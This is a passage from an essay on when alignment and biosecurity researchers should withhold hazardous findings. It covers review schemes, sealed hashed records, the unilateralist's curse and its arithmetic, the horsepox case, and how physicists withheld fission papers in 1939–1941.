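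Another participant suggested a rule that reveals nothing. An organization would publish a result only if it contributes more to alignment, relative to capabilities, than future research will on average. Kosoy pointed out that the comparison should include a researcher's own future work. Suppose everyone else produces one unit of alignment progress a year for every 100 units of capabilities progress, and one organization usually adds two units of alignment and one of capabilities. It then gets a disappointing result worth 0.02 units of alignment and one of capabilities. The result's ratio of 0.02 is twice everyone else's, but the ratio for the whole field, including the organization, is 3 to 101, or about 0.03, so the organization should withhold the result. Nobody can measure these quantities, but an organization that wrote down its estimates would at least give a later reviewer something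 to dispute.

Kosoy's guidelines would have been voluntary. Researchers who pledged to follow them would earn some trust, and people who were trusted enough might then get access to unpublished work. This could encourage people to follow the rules, but it would also recreate the hierarchy based on access to secrets that worries critics.

### A manual and an advice line

People who work on preventing engineered pandemics have had the same trouble for longer. One of them complained on the EA Forum that newcomers couldn't learn what was too hazardous to share. Senior people disagreed about this, and they couldn't always explain a decision without spreading the hazardous information. Newcomers therefore deferred to them and kept to a few approved projects, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

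The secrecy also made those projects hard to defend. The complainant estimated that powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion and last around five years. Any government asked to pay for them would want to know what threat justified the cost, and advocates felt unable to say. A professor sympathetic to effective altruism couldn't understand how they expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss.

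The complainant proposed a written manual, an advice line newcomers could text to ask whether something was hazardous, and a secure forum for more open discussion.

Bakerlee and Alexanian had already drafted a manual, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. They tell newcomers to avoid inventing new ways to cause harm, to use historical examples, and to consult others before acting. Most usefully, they list topics that seem safe and say where some of them stop being safe. For instance, people can discuss how some companies don't properly screen orders for synthetic DNA, but shouldn't name the companies. They can imagine a respiratory virus that kills 99% of those infected, but shouldn't speculate about its biology. Newcomers can learn a lot from examples like these, which outsiders can also challenge. Conjecture's policy had only five examples and didn't mark the limits of safe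 discussion in this way.

Bakerlee and Alexanian also offer to advise people personally, and ask them to leave sensitive details out of the first message. The offer is awkward because Bakerlee worked for Open Philanthropy, so a newcomer who admitted a mistake might be telling a potential funder. The manual partly deals with the problem by providing an anonymous form and noting that Alexanian doesn't make grants in the area.

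When asked, the two agree that all this caution is awful for people's ability to think clearly. They intend the guidance for beginners, and accept that someone well placed to reduce a threat may need to discuss it in detail.

### Formal reviews and time limits

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has gone further with a review process for biosecurity research, set out in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025). Researchers fill in a short form before submitting a proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting work or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. They score the likelihood and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a grid combines the scores into a risk category. Most projects can go ahead normally, but researchers have to withhold methods or data from some and may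 have to stop a few. An independent review body works with the organization's leaders on the harder cases.

At the end of the project, the researchers fill in both forms again. This catches hazards that nobody expected, and could also show that an early fear was exaggerated. Neither MIRI nor Conjecture committed to a second review like this.

The process takes a research team only an hour or two. But the researchers score their own work, and the leaders can decide at the proposal stage that they don't need the independent body. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fail, but official review hasn't been obviously better. They describe the American system as slow and opaque, and say that little research has gone through it.

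A single review at the end of a project is not enough if the danger changes later. An example from Bakerlee and Alexanian helps show why secrets should have time limits. Suppose a new bioweapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and everyone will learn about it in ten years anyway. Publishing it today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, the risk from this design rises by half. They conclude that the total risk rises by 2.5 percentage points, but that is a mistake if 5% is the design's share of the total risk. The total would then rise by 2.5%, for example from 10% to 10.25%.

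The harm from publishing also shrinks every year. After eight years of secrecy, publishing the design would add only two years of exposure. If the design could help someone develop a defence, the benefit of publishing might by then outweigh the harm.

A good rule would have secrecy about an AI result lapse on a set date unless someone gives a new written reason to extend it. This keeps the burden of proof on the people withholding the result, even after those who made the original decision have left. A fixed release date would be too rigid, because an insight might become dangerous only when AGI is close.

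### Dated sealed records

Researchers can also prove that they had an idea without revealing it. A cryptographic hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the document can recompute the string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, or write a different document that produces the same string. A researcher can publish the string today and the document in five years, and readers can then check that the text hasn't changed. Adding random characters to the document before hashing it stops people from testing guesses about what it says. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

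A sealed record would give researchers credit for ideas they withheld, and would eventually expose the worthless ones. That would partly solve the problem Millidge raises, that nobody can bet against a secret. But a researcher could seal 20 ideas and reveal only the one that proved right. To prevent this, an organization would have to number its sealed records publicly and account for every one.

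Conjecture would have found this hard to accept, because it wanted to hide how many secret projects it had and to keep secrets out of writing where possible. It also lasted only about four years, so an outside archive would have had to keep the documents, preferably encrypted.

### The trouble with reviewers

Somebody has to read a sealed record to judge whether the secret deserves protection now, and defenders of secrecy object that every reader might leak it. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues that a secret shared by a few people can't last, which would make even one reviewer too many. Bakerlee and Alexanian make the more measured point that it is very hard to tell who is trustworthy. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed his security checks and spied for the Soviet Union.

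Reviewers don't have to read everything, though. Suppose an organization has 50 secret files, and ten of them contain nothing dangerous. A reviewer who read five files chosen at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of those ten, and would learn only a tenth of the secrets. Reading ten files would raise the chance to 92%. This check works only if the organization lets someone else choose the files and the reviewer can recognize a harmless one.

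Critics worry instead that reviewers chosen by an organization will be insiders too. The "trusted sources" Conjecture had in mind all worked on alignment. Millidge adds that a small trusted group would soon get more requests than it could handle. Reviewers can come from a separate organization, as METR's did when they examined internal data at Anthropic, but they may still share friends, funders and assumptions with the people they check.

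An organization could reduce this problem by letting someone else appoint the reviewers, and by letting the reviewers publish how many secrets they examined and how many they thought it should release. It could also include reviewers from fields such as cryptography, who are used to judging disclosures and have no stake in alignment. They would be good at spotting a weak excuse for secrecy, but they might not know whether an idea about training AI systems was new. Capabilities researchers are the most likely to know that, but they are the people the secrecy is meant to exclude.

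## Should one person disclose when colleagues object?

Reviewers and sealed records help only if the person with the idea is willing to wait for them, and often nothing requires them to. A researcher who thinks an idea is safe can post it immediately, even if every colleague who has seen it would rather keep it private.

The usual argument for holding back comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help someone build a weapon or help others prepare a defence. Most of the group think it is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. That scientist may be just as sensible and well-meaning as the rest, but when any member can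 disclose, the one most optimistic about disclosure effectively decides for everyone.

The same thing happens outside laboratories. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported about two dozen rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done this but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The arithmetic of the curse

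Suppose *N* people can each disclose the same idea, and disclosing it has a true value *V* for the world, which is negative if disclosure does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*, so each person estimates it with an independent random error and discloses the idea if the estimate is above zero.

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the idea is harmful, a person stays silent unless the error is larger than −*V*, so the chance of silence is *F*(−*V*). The chance that all *N* people stay silent is *F*(−*V*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance *P* that at least one person discloses is therefore:

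*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error, and *F*(1) is about 0.84. The chance that the idea gets out is then 16% with one person, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. If the harm is twice as large, the chance with ten people is still 21%.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Adding people makes the group's average estimate more accurate, but it also raises the highest estimate, which is the one that matters when anyone can act. Auctions have the same problem, known as the "winner's curse". The person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

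### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this situation should be less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The first is for colleagues to pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may settle the disagreement. This is hard with a dangerous idea, because asking 20 people whether it is safe to share means sharing it with them. Some disagreements also remain after a full discussion.

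The second is for each person to discount their own estimate, as a careful bidder does at an auction. Before disclosing, a researcher would ask what the idea is probably worth if everyone else thinks it should stay private. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be if the true values of ideas are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person can disclose, they should do so if their estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should disclose only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

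In a group of four, a threshold of 1 lowers the chance of releasing an idea with a value of −1 from 50% to about 9%, while an idea with a value of +1 still gets out about 94% of the time. In practice, nobody can measure these values, and people rarely know how many others have had the same idea. But a researcher can still require a wider margin of safety when many others could have disclosed something and none has.

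The third way is to defer in action, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Dissenters keep their opinions and can still argue for them, but let the group decide. The group might follow existing laws or customs, or hold a majority vote. If people can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go. *Unilateralist's curse*, a reference page on the EA Forum, likewise recommends deliberation, a group procedure or a norm of deferring.

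Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because only one estimate would then count, and that person is as likely to err in one direction as the other. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend this, but it is a useful comparison. The following table applies the same model to five people:

| How the five decide | Chance that an idea with a value of −1 gets out | Chance that an idea with a value of +1 gets out |
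|---|---|---|
| Anyone can disclose | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does almost as well as averaging everyone's estimates, and it only requires people to say yes or no.

### When everyone must agree

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If all five people must agree, a useful idea stays secret 58% of the time, which is how often an equally harmful idea gets out when any one of them can disclose it. With ten people, the useful idea stays secret 82% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. *The Unilateralist’s Curse, an Explanation* gives the example of a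 grant that all of a fund's managers must approve.

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* had this problem because one cautious employee could usually have a project made secret, and any member of the project could then block its release.

Conjecture could reply that it would rather lose many useful results than release one that contributes to a catastrophe. But it could have been nearly as safe without requiring unanimity. Suppose that harmful and useful ideas are equally common and that each of five members recognizes either kind 84% of the time. If four votes were enough for a release, 82% of useful ideas would get out instead of 42%, along with only 0.3% of harmful ones. Unanimity would be the better rule only if releasing a harmful idea were more than about 150 times as bad as withholding a useful one.

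The principle of conformity also applies to vetoes. Before blocking a release, a member should ask how valuable the idea probably is, given that everyone else wants to publish it. In an organization that requires unanimity, the concern is a member who objects too readily, although discussions of the unilateralist's curse in AI safety usually focus on people who disclose too readily.

### Would sensible people fall for it?

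The formula describes people who act on their own estimates without considering what other people's silence means. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational altruists would take that silence into account. The post applies Feddersen and Pesendorfer's (1998) work on voting to the HIV example.

Suppose 15 scientists could each write a paper about the discovery, and one paper would make it public. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is 75% likely to be right. If publication would be bad and everyone follows their own impression, the chance that at least one of them writes a paper is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%.

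But a scientist who favours publication can also reason that their decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, since otherwise the paper will appear anyway. If the others are following their impressions, their silence means that all 14 had unfavourable ones. The odds against publication being good are then about 1.6 million to one, so the scientist should stay silent too.

The others can work this out too, and will then stay silent whatever they think. The scientist can no longer learn anything from their silence, and so should write the paper after all.

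The way out of this circle is to act at random. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour, each scientist with a favourable impression writes the paper with some probability *s*. This has to make the scientist indifferent between writing and staying silent, which requires:

0.75 × (1 − 0.75*s*)¹⁴ = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25*s*)¹⁴

The left side is the chance of one favourable impression and 14 silences if publication is good, and the right side is the same chance if publication is bad. Solving for *s* gives about 14.5%. The group then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time and fails to publish a useful one about 18% of the time. With a majority vote, each mistake happens less than 2% of the time.

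If well-meaning people each follow their own impressions, the chance that someone publishes a harmful discovery approaches 100% as their numbers grow. In this equilibrium, it settles at only about 42%. That is still high, and letting the tallest of the 15 decide would produce fewer mistakes overall, with a 25% chance of each kind. If people's impressions were 95% accurate, the equilibrium chance would settle at about 15%.

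Real people do some of this reasoning. The post cites experiments in which individual jurors behaved roughly as the theory predicts, although the theory predicted the verdicts less well. It also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. But firms bid repeatedly and find out when they have paid too much, whereas a researcher may face a decision about a dangerous idea only once or twice and might never learn whether it was right.

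The same theory gives a reason to distrust unanimous juries. A juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else votes to convict too, which suggests that the defendant is guilty, so jurors may convict against their own impression of the evidence. In simple models, this leads to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than a majority vote does. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds with a model in which jurors can talk to one another and a mistrial is possible. Staff at Conjecture could also talk to one another, but they had no equivalent of a mistrial, which can lead to a new trial with different jurors. If they couldn't agree about a project, it stayed secret.

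### Ellsberg, the hydrogen bomb and who gets a vote

History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied nearly everyone around them started much of what we now regard as progress. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

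Bostrom and colleagues suggest that more people should have a say. A vote among everyone affected by the war might have favoured the leak. In their general example, two of the three people able to carry out a plan support it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Counting only people able to act can also exclude those who thought the plan was bad and never acquired the means to carry it out.

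A wider vote would be hard to hold because the public can't vote on a secret without learning it. Someone could instead imagine how the public would vote, but a person determined to publish can always imagine a yes.

Who gets a vote matters just as much in another of their examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought secrecy let a security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Consulting the people who already knew the secret would have been pointless, because they were the elite the staff were objecting to. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

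An alignment organization has the same difficulty if it asks only people with access to its secrets whether to disclose them. Most of those people work there because they accept its view of the danger, and anyone who thought the secrecy was foolish may have left or never joined.

In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein gives the historical record more weight than Bostrom and colleagues do. Hornbein adds to the list of people who did good by acting alone, naming Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Hornbein also found that a 2013 draft of Bostrom and colleagues’ paper on the curse acknowledged that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and that the published version left this out.

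A list of heroic dissenters can't settle the matter, since people remember successful dissenters better than reckless ones. But Hornbein also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, both from loyalty to their friends and from the risk of losing funding, promotion or their freedom. If this pressure stops too many people from acting alone, a principle of conformity will make things worse.

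Bostrom and colleagues accept the logic but think science has changed. Scholars used to defer far too much to authority, but scientists now win prizes for being original and being first.

Incentives to disclose vary within AI safety. An independent researcher with a blog gains readers by posting a clever idea and faces no formal penalty if it turns out to be harmful. An employee at Conjecture would have been dismissed for deliberately leaking such an idea. Probably only the researcher needs an extra reason to hesitate, since the employee already has enough.

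Ellsberg's case also differs from a dispute about a dangerous technique because his colleagues had a stake in the outcome. A commenter on Hornbein's post pointed out that many of them had taken part in what the papers revealed. The unilateralist's curse is a problem for people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. When the people responsible for misconduct object to an employee reporting it, their objections are weak evidence about the public good. The employee can often describe the misconduct without revealing hazardous technical details.

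### Colleagues who think alike

Objections are much better evidence when people reach them independently. Suppose a researcher's favourable impression of a disclosure is 75% likely to be right, and three equally reliable colleagues object. If they reached their views separately, the chance that the disclosure is good falls to 10%. If two of them took their opinion from the third, the three objections count as one, and the chance is 50%.

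A commenter on Hornbein's post describes an extreme version, in which 90% of a population take their views on some topic from the same guru. Anything the guru approves of then looks like a collective decision, and anything the guru dislikes looks unilateral, even if the other 10% reached the opposite view independently of one another. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally".

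Colleagues in AI safety often share friends, funders and favourite authors, so they may misjudge an idea in the same way. This weakens both the unilateralist's curse and the protection that a majority vote gives against it. If five people's errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them releases the harmful idea, while a majority vote is wrong 3% of the time. If they always make the same error, both figures are 16%, so the vote gives no protection. A commenter on *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* warned that its result also fails if people's errors aren't independent.

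Silence is even harder to interpret than an objection. The formula assumes that everyone who could disclose an idea has considered doing so, but some of them haven't thought of the idea and others find it too dull to write up. A researcher who would be the first to publish an idea therefore can't infer from others' silence that they all judged it dangerous.

Asking one colleague from outside the group, or from another field, may therefore be more informative than asking several from the same office. If outside colleagues also object, and have nothing to lose from the disclosure, a lone researcher has a strong reason to wait.

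### What institutions already do

People don't always have to correct for the unilateralist's curse themselves, because institutions often correct for it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. Many others are doing similar searches, so this researcher may well be the most optimistic. But they should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, a market benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail.

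Armstrong thought individuals should worry about the curse in three situations: when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new. He placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three.

His argument is a good answer to anyone who would apply the principle of conformity to every blog post. It also explains why publishing a dangerous idea is different from proposing a drug, since a drug that fails a trial never reaches the public, while an idea posted on a forum is public immediately and nobody can recall it.

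A single refusal can also defeat an informal agreement to keep quiet, as the physicist Frédéric Joliot's did in 1939.

### The horsepox case

The synthesis of horsepox shows how hard it is to recognize the unilateralist's curse in practice. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis was an example of the curse, and imagined one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that ought to be left alone. If each of the 100 has only a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one will is 63%.

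David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus with money from Tonix, a pharmaceutical company. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), they wanted to show that the virus could be made in a laboratory, and hoped that this would eventually lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. They ordered pieces of DNA from a commercial firm for about $100,000 and had infectious horsepox by the summer of 2016. Two journals rejected their paper before another published it in January 2018.

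The people involved seem to have been too optimistic. Koblentz's *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* found that the scientific basis for the claimed benefits was weak and that the business case was even weaker.

Sharing information might also have prevented the horsepox synthesis. Lederman, who spoke for Tonix, told NPR that a main reason for making the virus was that no natural sample seemed to be available (KPBS, 2018). But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, which Evans had traced in 2014, and telling Lederman about it would have endangered nobody. Lederman said he would not have been interested in synthesizing horsepox if he had known he could get a natural sample.

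Publication is also subject to a version of the unilateralist's curse, because authors can keep submitting a paper until a journal accepts it. If each of three journals has a 16% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 40%.

But experts disagreed about whether publication did more harm than good. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that it made smallpox easier to create and that the benefits didn't justify this. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* was more reassuring, concluding that only highly experienced people could misuse the work, and that they would need extra time and money because the tools had been developed for a virus that is more similar to horsepox than smallpox is.

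The case also fits the theory imperfectly because Tonix had a commercial interest in the result. The curse is supposed to arise even among pure altruists, so the company's hope of selling a vaccine is a separate explanation for its decision. Other laboratories may have left horsepox alone because they had no use for it, not because they thought it was dangerous.

The objections of 2018 did not end this kind of work. Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to care when the same company was involved in a second synthesis. Esvelt proposed that nearly all companies that make DNA screen orders for hazardous sequences, using encryption to keep the orders confidential. This remedy would not depend on every scientist's restraint. AI researchers have no equivalent for ideas, which don't have to pass through a supplier.

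### Keeping other people's secrets

In *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, some alignment researchers propose a narrower rule for ideas they learn from one another. Under this rule, a researcher would not pass on an idea if the person who shared it thinks spreading it would be dangerous, even if the researcher thinks the worry is absurd. "Exfohazardous" comes from "exfohazard", Yudkowsky's word for information that endangers everyone if it spreads.

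The argument is that researchers have very different theories of how AI could go wrong, and the correct theory may look unconvincing to most of them. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless under their own theory, dangerous ideas will get out too. Or people will learn to confide only in those who already agree with them, and each group will become an echo chamber.

The post's rule exempts anything the researcher already knew or later discovers independently. Without this exemption, the rule would let any stranger silence a researcher. The post's example is someone in the street insisting that nobody should ever mention birds.

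One reader still thought the policy was terrible. They asked whether someone who heard about Alice's research from Alice would have to obey Bob if he considered it dangerous, even though he had nothing to do with the conversation. Another commenter replied that only the person who passed on the idea could restrict it, and the post's author confirmed this. The reader accepted the answer and restated the rule to say that a listener must keep an idea quiet only until the date they would have learned it without being told. Someone who hears an idea in March, and would have worked it out alone by June, can discuss it from June onwards.

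This rule is much easier to defend than a general duty to defer. The listener gives up only what they gained from the conversation, and doesn't have to agree that the idea is dangerous. Most people already keep secrets on roughly these terms. The rule also makes it easier to consult colleagues before disclosing an idea, because the person asking doesn't have to worry that the listener will publish it.

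However, nobody knows exactly when they would have thought of something on their own, and a listener who wants to publish will be tempted to choose an early date. According to the post, hearing an idea can also nudge people towards research that leads them to it, making a discovery feel independent when it isn't.

The rule does the most harm when the secret is a bad idea. The post gives publishing a refutation as an example of what a listener shouldn't do, so a researcher who hears a supposedly dangerous idea and recognizes it as worthless can't show anyone why. This protects the kind of unearned reputation that Millidge complained about. The researcher could still say publicly that they had heard the idea and weren't impressed, but readers would have to take their word for it.

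The rule also does not require the listener to agree in advance. Someone can mention an idea over lunch, call it hazardous, and leave the listener with an obligation they never accepted. It would be fairer to ask first and say roughly what the subject is. A researcher already working on that subject could then decline to hear the idea, or write down what they know beforehand so they can later prove which parts were their own.

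## What nuclear physicists achieved by withholding papers, 1939–1940

Defenders of voluntary secrecy most often cite the physicists who tried to keep the possibility of an atomic bomb from Nazi Germany by withholding papers, though no law required it. They failed in 1939, when a laboratory in Paris refused to join, but succeeded a year later in the United States. It is much less certain that their success slowed Germany down.

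### Szilard's appeal and a vote of two to one

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who fled Germany in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction later that year. If one neutron could make an atom's nucleus release two more, those could set off two more nuclei, and so on, releasing enormous energy. The historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

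In December 1938, chemists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on it secret. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

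In early February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. He said only that some scientists in New York might decide to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's team assumed Szilard had given up the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

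Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, both Hungarian refugees, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's wish. He was outvoted two to one and asked the journal to wait. Bostrom and colleagues later recommended roughly this kind of deference.

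When Fermi saw the French paper, he concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons each fission releases.

### Joliot's refusal

On 31 March a friend of Szilard's cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support, and the editor of the Physical Review agreed to take part. Niels Bohr also agreed to help, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

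Joliot's team refused for several reasons. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. His team also doubted that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They expected nuclear power to arrive long before nuclear weapons, and thought they might not get money to develop it if others published first. They also did not believe that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands.

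A news service made matters worse by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery. That group had found a different and harmless kind of neutron emission. Joliot's team called the plan "very reasonable" but too late. Szilard explained the mistake, but Joliot replied that he would publish anyway.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that within days a physicist in Germany wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and two chemists wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. Officials met on 29 April and decided to obtain all the uranium in the country. When war began in September, Germany was the only power with a military office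 devoted entirely to fission. The French paper also prompted British scientists to warn their government.

Had Joliot agreed to withhold his papers, it might have gained only a few months, even though his refusal looks like a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. An American science magazine had connected fission with explosives as early as 11 February. In June a physicist in Berlin published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would explode.

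### Breit's committee

After war broke out, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing on it almost as before. Szilard hoped a new government committee on uranium would act. At one of its meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already started withholding work in February, when he sent the Physical Review a paper showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work and asked the editor not to print it. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognized that holding back work was a sacrifice for people who had not yet made their names, and suggested a fund to compensate them.

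In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium. Turner predicted that in a reactor uranium-238 would turn into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, giving the impression of an official policy, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication. But on 15 June the journal printed a paper by Berkeley researchers who reported the first step of the process without seeing its connection with fission.

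Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, created a formal system for screening uranium papers before publication. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates his proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, whereas Weart places it around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him any uranium papers that might be harmful to publish. He circulated these by post to a small committee of physicists, who approved the harmless ones and held back the rest. Authors would keep credit for the original date, and Breit expected to publish their papers eventually, with thanks for their public spirit.

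Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals published about fission, without any legal power. The official history calls the arrangement very successful, but adds that most physicists soon moved to war work, leaving the committee hardly any papers to review. The Physical Review printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024).

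Szilard's first campaign, which failed in 1939, may still have helped. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that it had only modest success but got physicists thinking about weapons and led to their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds.

### Why graphite mattered

The most famous withheld result was a measurement of graphite. Neutrons leave a split nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting the next one. A *moderator* is a material that slows neutrons as they bounce off its nuclei. It must absorb very few of them, or the chain reaction will die out.

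Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was very scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to obtain. With either, physicists could hope to run a reactor on natural uranium and use it to make plutonium. Chemically separating plutonium from uranium is far easier than separating uranium-235, the rare explosive form, from the uranium-238 it is mixed with.

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper". But Fermi kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, also asked him to.

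In January 1941 Walther Bothe and a colleague in Heidelberg made their own measurement. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, called its absorption cross-section. Bothe placed a source of neutrons inside a large sphere of graphite and measured *L*, the typical distance they spread. The absorption cross-section σₐ is then:

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here *N* is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the cross-section for bouncing off a nucleus. The result was 9.2 millibarns (a millibarn is a tiny unit of area). Bothe burned some of the graphite, tested the ash, and estimated that impurities accounted for 1.7 millibarns. That left 7.5 for the carbon, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work if carbon's value was above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable.

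Fermi and Anderson had got 3.0, close to the modern figure of about 3.2 for pure carbon. A German physicist who compared 3.0 with 7.5 might well have suspected that something was wrong with Bothe's graphite. Germany instead relied on heavy water and never had enough. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi and Anderson's result could "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

### Whether silence held Germany back

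Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examine the wartime measurements in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and dispute most of this story. They think Fermi got so close to the right answer by accident, because errors in the experiment cancelled out the effect of impurities. When Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Fermi and Bothe both used a value of σₛ about a fifth too low.

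Fermi ran into the same puzzle as Bothe in the same month, January 1941. He burned some graphite and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as he expected. The missing impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly and partly escapes when graphite burns. Szilard guessed this, but a physicist at another graphite company, which had tested the same type of graphite for impurities, thought it unlikely.

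The Germans found the boron too. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, detected it in April 1941 in the type of graphite Bothe had used. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, and the army's practice of distributing reports only to those who needed to know probably contributed. But the army knew. In its review of February 1942, it acknowledged the boron and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

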